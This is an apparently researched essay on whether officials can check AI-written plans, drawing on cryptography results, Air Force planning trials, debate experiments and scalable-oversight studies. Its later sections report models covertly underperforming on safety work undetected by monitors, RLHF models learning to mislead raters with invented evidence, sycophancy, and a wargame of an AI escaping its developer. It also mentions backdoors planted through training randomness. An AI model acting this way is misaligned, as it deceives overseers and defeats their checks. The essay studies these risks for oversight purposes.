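Christiano accepts much of this view. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn useful things beforehand, since researchers can already build small-scale models of the failures they fear and test remedies on them. He also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people could not verify an AI system's proposals, because in almost every area of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it.

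Christiano's other reasons concern timing. He expects AI systems to speed up research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He sees no reason for them to become superhuman at manipulating people before they become superhuman at research, since developers will train them mainly for research and give them tools for it. He also thinks the search for one pivotal act is misguided because many smaller contributions could reduce the danger. If he is right, governments will receive a long series of plans they can mostly follow before anything like the peace plan arrives, and can improve their methods in the meantime.

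Christiano says that he states most of these disagreements without argument. His appeal to research and development also leaves out a difficulty of foreign policy, which is that governments usually cannot test a strategy beforehand as engineers can test a design. In a footnote he concedes that an AI system might tamper with sensors in ways that people could not recognise however long they examined its proposed actions, and that some bad actions have no visible consequences for years. He and Yudkowsky therefore seem to disagree more about how much useful work AI will do before uncheckable plans appear than about whether such plans are possible.

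In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues more fully that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could not play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge work without redoing it. Leike's most precise example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

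That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees that agree might also both be wrong, since they might favor the same fashionable but mistaken idea. Leike acknowledges that academic research is notoriously difficult to evaluate and claims only that the reviews carry a meaningful signal.

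He also argues that if nobody could recognise a good solution to alignment, human research would be in trouble too, because whoever found the solution could not convince anyone else to use it. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks people could solve the problem without AI. The comparison is imperfect, however, because human researchers may make mistakes but are unlikely to mislead people deliberately.

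Leike names exceptions that matter for plans. Food supplements are often poor because buyers cannot test them without a laboratory. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss the weakness. Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, as when reviewers must judge code that is too dangerous to run. Reviewers of the peace plan would lack such feedback too. Leike's aim was more modest than checking such a plan, since he wanted an AI system to do alignment research that specialists would then evaluate.

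By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that simple changes to training had made recent models behave much better, but attributes this partly to researchers still being able to read and understand what the models produced. Leike expects that many current methods will no longer work as they do now once people can't understand a model's actions on many tasks, and he calls this problem unsolved. His team spent much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight trying to supervise "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear right answers, and made little progress. Most government strategies are tasks of this kind.

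### Refusing, restricting or not building

A government that accepts this view could refuse any plan its reviewers do not understand, and it would keep this power as AI improves. Rost notes that a regulator can order a system to shut down without knowing how it works, and a minister can reject a plan without understanding it. Deciding which plans to reject is harder, because a fluent explanation can make reviewers think they understand more than they do. They could test themselves by changing one premise, writing down how the plan should change, and asking the system to revise it. If they keep guessing wrong, they have not understood the plan. Guessing right would be weaker evidence, since a deceptive system could keep its story consistent. Refusing the peace plan would also prolong the war if the plan would have worked.

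A less drastic policy is to accept only plans that people can check, such as a monitored withdrawal in exchange for prisoners, even if peace would take longer. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot work for pivotal acts, because no plan that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. But most government work, such as moving more freight by rail, does not need a plan that powerful, so his objection has little force there. A deceptive system could still hide a harmful step in a familiar-looking plan, and a formal proof would show only that the plan works in a model of the world, which may omit something important, such as a militia.

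The remaining option is to stop building systems that could write such plans. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this as well. He expects five other developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An agreement among the leading developers would therefore only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Christiano agrees that a ban would be difficult, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Without a ban, a government could refuse every plan it did not understand and still be affected by plans that other governments and companies had accepted.

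## Is a plan easier to check than to write?

Christiano and Leike expect that people can check work they could not have produced, while Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt that this is true of the most important plans. Both sides argued largely from analogies to things like air conditioners and football matches. By the end of 2026, experts had judged AI-written mathematics, battle plans and research, and these cases are better evidence than the analogies.

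### A proof about encryption

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, which protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal version of its Claude model had found the results. They mattered to governments because two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

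Both standards use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient but may also help an attacker. The most prominent of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. It runs in *quasi-polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems, especially those without the extra pattern.

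Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, so a computer can confirm every step. Martin reports that only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers. A bank also could not use Lean to decide whether to keep using ML-KEM.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts of its papers on lattice cryptography to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers, so the panel had taken two weeks to reach a provisional judgement. In the meantime, false claims spread on social media that AI had broken RSA, an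 older and very widely used form of encryption.

The panel gives the algorithm's running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. In both standards n is 256, and its logarithm to base 2 is 8. If poly(k) were equal to 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, which is 2⁶⁴ or about 18 billion billion. The panel estimated that the real cost is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the standards. Written as a power of 256, that is an exponent of more than 125 instead of 8. The formula fits both numbers, so someone who had checked the proof and nothing else would not know whether anybody's messages were in danger.

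The panel also looked at how engineers strengthen the standards. The new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but the more secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k instead. The computation required also grows exponentially with a power of k, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) when only the main paper's title had leaked. He saw no imminent danger but concluded that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update he added after the main paper came out.

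CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers, because organisations that delayed would keep using older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to approve more kinds of encryption, even if they are less efficient. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

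Other experts accepted the same result but gave somewhat different advice. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys was more likely to expose their data than the new attack. He thought it would take "weeks or months" to establish what the results mean for the standards. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still ranked both standards among the strongest available. Years earlier, Aaronson had asked why the standards bodies did not accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem. These people disagree mainly about how much inconvenience to accept now for protection against an attack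 that nobody has found yet.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk systems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will also retire older encryption earlier than planned, but has given no dates. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that the statement names no algorithms and contains no technical detail. Readers therefore have to take NIST's conclusion on trust, whereas anyone with a computer can check Anthropic's proof.

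Outside experts also have to take some of the discoveries on trust. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had told them about other findings, which affect some encryption now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not say which encryption was affected, and Soghoian describes outside experts trying to guess from the algorithms that the government's guidance singled out. The findings might be easy to check, but the experts could not check them without being told what they were.

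### Checking an attack and checking a design

An earlier result was easier to judge because people could run it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). A computer can carry out 2³⁸ steps, so a sceptic can generate a fresh key and see whether the attack recovers it.

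The model worked on the attack for about 60 hours. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, and its designers withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack. The designers had known about the attack since June, but they still confirmed within weeks a weakness that experts had failed to find in four years. For this kind of work, Leike is right that evaluation is easier than generation.

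The same history also supports Wentworth. The two rounds of review checked HAWK itself and missed the weakness. A single successful attack shows that a design is insecure, but a design is secure only if every attack anyone might think of would fail. Checking most government plans is more like checking the design than checking the attack. The ministry wants to know that the rail freight plan has no serious flaw, but a reviewer who finds none may have looked in the wrong places.

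Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes a related point about the lattice papers, that a verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it. The cryptographers at least had a precise result to start from, which military planners rarely have.

### Battle plans in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies built AI planning tools and tested them beside military staff. A general told reporters that in the second trial, DASH-2, staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air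 Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The companies had only two weeks to build the tools, and the general expected a longer effort to reduce the errors.

In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, Henley describes the task as choosing the best available weapon for each target, which is narrower than planning a whole operation. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, which is consistent with the general's complaint if the people also made many mistakes. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour.

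Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to review each plan. The time is a guess, but it shows how the work shifts from writing to checking:

| Author | Plans | Time to write them | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| AI tools | 10 | 8 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One company's tool, over an hour | 6,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

For staff, reviewing takes about twice as long as writing. For the ten AI plans it takes 750 times as long.

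However, a commander needs only one good plan for each problem, not 6,000 reviewed plans, and each company offered about 300. If 70% of them are valid, an expert who reads them in random order will reach a valid one after 1.4 plans on average, or about 14 minutes. This assumes that the expert recognises every bad plan, which is optimistic when the errors are subtle. If the expert approves every good plan but also 30% of the bad ones, the first plan approved will be flawed about 11% of the time.

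The software would probably rank the options and show the expert the top few. Ranking saves time, but it can bring flawed plans to the top. If the software ignores cloud cover, a strike that relies on a camera may look cheaper and quicker than one that uses radar, and so rank higher. An expert reading the top three plans may then find the same error in all of them.

Shared errors are also easier to repair. Henley mentions one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. For a tool that produces 6,000 solutions, that would correct at least 1,200 of them. An expert could check a random sample of 100 plans in about 17 hours, estimate the error rate to within roughly nine percentage points, and look for shared causes. The commander would still need someone to check the particular plan before anyone flies it.

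### How the best tool reached 97%

In DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, people and AI tools worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a navy ship that had lost power. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and the military participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for those written by people. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

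The Air Force ran the trial and also judged which plans were viable. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the percentages but not the scoring method, so readers cannot tell how strict the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. The percentages also compare the best tool with people in general. The best human team may have done better than 48%, and the weakest tool much worse than 97%.

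Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The trial used unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data that the staff knew from their jobs, since approving new software for the real ones might have taken months. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human planners often forgot or misremembered under time pressure. The company with the best tool cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewrote the text guidance to prepare them for its software.

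The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which the general had named as a source of error in DASH-2, and staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the companies had fixed the sensor problem. A lieutenant who used the tools told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Even with these caveats, the trial is some evidence that checking a tactical plan is easier than writing one. The judges could assess each plan's viability afterwards, with the weapons data in front of them. Much of the difference between 97% and 48% may come from memory. A simple program that compares each plan with the fuel and range tables would catch many of the mistakes people make under stress, whoever wrote the plan. But nobody carried out the plans against a real enemy, so "viable" means only that the judges thought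 the plans could work. Writing courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan.

Later trials have focused on connecting the tools. In May 2026, a two-week exercise called MASH combined software from the first three DASH trials to solve problems across air, space, cyber, sea and land, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that analysts were still working on the data in July, when early trends resembled the earlier results. In a further DASH trial, government-owned software ran competing companies' tools in one place, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. With this setup, reviewers could give every tool the same problem and publish the results for the weakest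 as well as the best.

### Grading work that has no answer key

Policy papers are harder to score than weapon assignments because no table lists the right answer. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, graded comparable work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and held the results to the standard it expects of its employees.

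None of the models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The graders therefore saw a large difference in quality that the benchmarks did not show. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

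This supports the view that experts can evaluate open-ended work without an answer key. But Epoch's graders could have done the tasks themselves. A reader has to know which finding is most important to notice that a report has buried it. A ministry's transport economists could probably grade an AI's summary of freight statistics in the same way. Their grades would be less reliable for a strategy that none of them could have written, since they might mistake a good idea they did not understand for an error. Another organisation might also have graded Epoch's tasks differently.

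### Learning a strategy that nobody taught

Chess offers a better test of whether experts can understand ideas they did not come up with. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players did not already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four leading grandmasters.

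When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its artificial neurons take on a pattern of values. The researchers compared the patterns for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those for lines it rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two. They treated each direction as a possible concept, then removed the concepts that already appeared in human games and those that another version of the program could not learn from examples.

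They chose positions that illustrated each remaining concept. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them, so they had to work them out from the moves. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

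The study was small and had no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A bigger limitation is that the researchers removed concepts that another program could not learn, which left those most likely to be teachable. The result shows that experts can learn some strategies that no person had taught them, but not what share of AlphaZero's play they could learn.

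An official could use the same method on the rail freight plan. They could ask the AI system for ten smaller cases in which the same idea applies, rather than for an explanation, then predict its recommendation for each and compare the answers. If the predictions improve on new cases, the official has probably learned something about how the plan works. This is a more demanding version of changing one premise and guessing the result. Better predictions still would not show that the idea is right. Chess players can test an idea by playing thousands of games, but a government has few past ceasefires to learn from, and no two are alike.

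### Wrong answers that look right

The grandmasters' teacher was trained to win at chess, not to impress them. Companies train language models partly on people's approval, which can make the models' mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

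"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports an experiment in which people judged a model's answers from before and after it was trained to produce answers that people rate highly. They had three to ten minutes for each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long passage or a computer program. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 on the programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were hard to read.

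The experiment used small models that are long out of date, and short time limits favour a persuasive author. But a ministry with a deadline also imposes a time limit, and the calculation above allowed ten minutes for a battle plan. The ratio of writing time to checking time is therefore a poor guide on its own, since an AI system may make its plans quicker to approve by making their faults less visible.

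The problem later appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, tests with users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the user tests and released the update. The experts had noticed a fault that they could not measure, which gives some support to human review, but such review helps little if officials overrule the reviewers' doubts.

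Training can also help the reviewer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. People with little time then became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When they rewarded the model only for correctness, its solutions became harder to follow. They also trained a version to fool the weaker model, and it became better at fooling people too. School mathematics has right answers to train on, so the method may not work for regulations.

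### The answer for different kinds of plan

Proofs are far easier to check than to write, and so are attacks that a computer can run. For these, it hardly matters that an AI system is more capable than the people checking its work. Governments should ask for outputs that can be checked this way whenever they can. An AI-generated plan for a rail timetable could come with a program that confirms that no two trains need the same track at once. The ministry would still need people like the CIRG cryptographers to explain what follows from what the program has confirmed.

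Tactical plans are partly checkable. Software can compare them with tables of fuel and range, and experienced officers can judge the rest in minutes if they have the data and are not under fire. The DASH trials provide little evidence on whether those officers can predict how an enemy will respond.

Regulations and economic policies contain many claims, such as those about legal powers or the number of free slots on a line, that specialists can check much faster than they could write the plan. Epoch's exercise suggests that specialists can also recognise mediocre analysis. They can't check a forecast that haulage firms will cut their prices in 2031 as easily, because they would have to make their own forecast.

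Foreign policy strategies are the hardest for a reviewer to check. Diplomats can notice that a peace plan omits an armed group or contains an unlawful clause, but none of these cases suggests they could confirm that moving a radar station will help to end a war.

For all these kinds of plan, people are much better at confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out than at confirming that a plan has none. The value of a clean review therefore depends on how many faults the reviewer would have caught. Suppose 30% of plans have a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 70% of the flawed plans, a plan that passes has an 11% chance of being flawed. If they catch only 20%, which may be generous for the peace plan, the chance is still 26%, so the government has learned almost nothing from the review.

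## Can governments trust AI reviewers?

Officials who use AI systems to review a plan still have to reach the right verdict from what those systems report. Researchers have studied this problem mainly through debate, using questions with known answers so they can measure how often the judge is right with and without help.

### Early experiments on debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI systems argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge could not read the story, only the arguments and quotations that a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two possible answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

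For comparison, Khan and colleagues gave other judges a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. With this adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the single adviser was. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where a quotation can settle the dispute.

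The quotations may explain much of the benefit of debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On questions about an article, judges who watched a debate did no better than judges who read the article. An official might therefore gain most from debate on the parts of a four-hundred-page plan that they have no time to read.

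According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate should help when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the paper's results are consistent with that. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of argument helped a deliberately weakened AI judge but not a standard one.

### A widening gap in ability

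A judge who is too far behind the debaters may be unable to follow them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They treated it as a contest between a guard and a more capable AI system that tries to defeat it, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

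1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With a 400-point gap, the guard wins one contest in 11, or about 9%. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. With a 400-point gap on that scale, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. Each model also had separate ratings for its skill in four games, because a model that writes much better answers may be only slightly better at hiding a fault in a program.

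| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The estimates come from trends fitted to the games and already assume the best use of intermediate models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other estimates but almost no help, because a judge who guessed between two answers would be right 50% of the time.

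In the wargame, one model plays an AI system that tries to win its developer's trust and escape, another plays the monitor, and a third narrates events and decides who won, so the wargame figure is not a result about military plans. The outcome depends heavily on what the narrator, an older Gemini model, treats as plausible, so the trends are more useful than the percentages. In both debate and the wargame, more capable guards did better, while more capable opponents gained little. A ministry should therefore use the strongest reviewer it can get, even if a weaker one is cheaper and easier to trust.

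### Human judges and contested claims

Officials often have opinions about a policy before they read a plan for it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge disputed factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser.

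The overall change with the adviser was small because large shifts in both directions partly cancelled out. When the adviser argued for the truth against a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When it argued against a right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Judges' confidence also became unreliable. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after talking to the adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

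*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as those judges. That includes an official who asks one AI system whether a plan is sound. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a real reviewer should be wrong less than half the time, but the official can't tell when it is wrong.

The benefit of debate also appears with newer models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. About half of the 507 human participants started with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing,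 while a single adviser produced no improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A ministry could use this method by having officials record their verdicts separately before they meet.

AI judges were less predictable. Debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the facts were probably already in the AI judges' training data, so debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts verified them. Even so, a ministry that replaces its human judge with an AI one cannot assume debate will still help.

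Style, as well as evidence, can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The technique moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

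People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and two of them may have been harder. Participants who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Similarly, the official in the debate about the rail freight plan made progress by asking for the maintenance schedule.

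*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of a subject, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. People already confident of the truth resisted better. Officials are likely to be unsure about any plan that nobody on their staff could have written, so they may be among the people easiest to mislead.

### From test questions to strategies

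In these debate experiments, one of two answers was right and somebody knew which. Some questions about a plan are similar. Checking whether the timetable has 40 free slots resembles answering a question about a story that the judge hasn't read, and checking whether earlier cuts in rail charges moved freight to rail resembles judging a disputed claim about COVID-19. But nobody will know for ten years whether the forecast that 12% of lorry freight will move to rail is right, and there will never be a known right answer to whether three terminals should close.

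A debate about a strategy may also have no truthful side. If both systems wrongly assumed that haulage firms would keep their present prices, neither would point out the error. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also found, using only AI judges, that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If the defender and the critic both rate a plan highly, the critic may therefore lose because it argues less persuasively.

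*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance on a task closer to a ministry's work. Reviewers checked requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment in court cases about unpaid debts, which is similar to checking a plan's legal references and dates. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they took by more than a quarter.

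Researchers can use expert opinion where no answer key exists. Three social scientists with doctorates graded 280 pieces of AI-assisted research for *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), and their agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough agreement to compare reviewers but not to settle a close case. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One said the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience. Another said an AI reviewer had found a major problem that no human reviewer raised. If the same is true of plans, an AI reviewer would find technical problems such as the error in the traffic model, while a retired train driver would find practical ones such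 as why the night slots are useless.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Two more tests support the earlier finding that AI reviewers from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that Jev, a cheaper grading model, had got wrong with high confidence. In 82 of them, the median verdict of judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may themselves be mistaken, which would make the overlap look worse than it is. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

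AI reviewers may also favour work that resembles their own. In Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks, models preferred their own output to better human work, and Kim and colleagues found that AI judges accept mistakes they would have made themselves. This matters most if a ministry uses the same model to write and review a plan. It could also bias an AI reviewer that compares a plan written by officials with one written by AI.

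An AI reviewer that first rejects a plan can be too easily won over by an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that work with both images and text. When judges were given a plausible explanation for an answer they had called definitely incorrect, they accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% when the explanation had no content. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones, so an honest author could mislead a reviewer by accident. A ministry could show its AI reviewer the proposed actions first, record the verdict, and only then supply the reasons. If the verdict changes, an official should find out which fact changed it.

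### Reviewers that hold back

An AI reviewer might find a flaw and not report it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

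Reviewing a ministry's plan is different work, so the finding does not show that reviewers will do the same there. But some government plans, such as one for a blockade, could also raise ethical doubts. A ministry could test a reviewer by planting the same arithmetic error in a blockade plan and a food delivery plan. If the reviewer repeatedly finds the error only in the food plan, officials should not rely on its reviews of military plans.

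### Teams of reviewers

A ministry might divide a long plan among several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

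Sepsis detection programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. When the task was to write a program that recommends news articles, the same model's teams did only three points worse than single agents at keeping out misinformation. A ministry therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

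On the sepsis task, the agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they saw a problem outside their own part, they often ignored it or left it to others. These differences accounted for about 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

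Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when one of the older models wrote consulting proposals, which are closer to government plans. However, they tested only Claude models, and an AI system graded the proposals. Their remedy would be easy to copy. A lead reviewer should check the chapters against each other, because if one agent reviews the rail timetable and another reviews the maintenance chapter, neither may notice that engineers close the junction on nights when trains are scheduled to use it.

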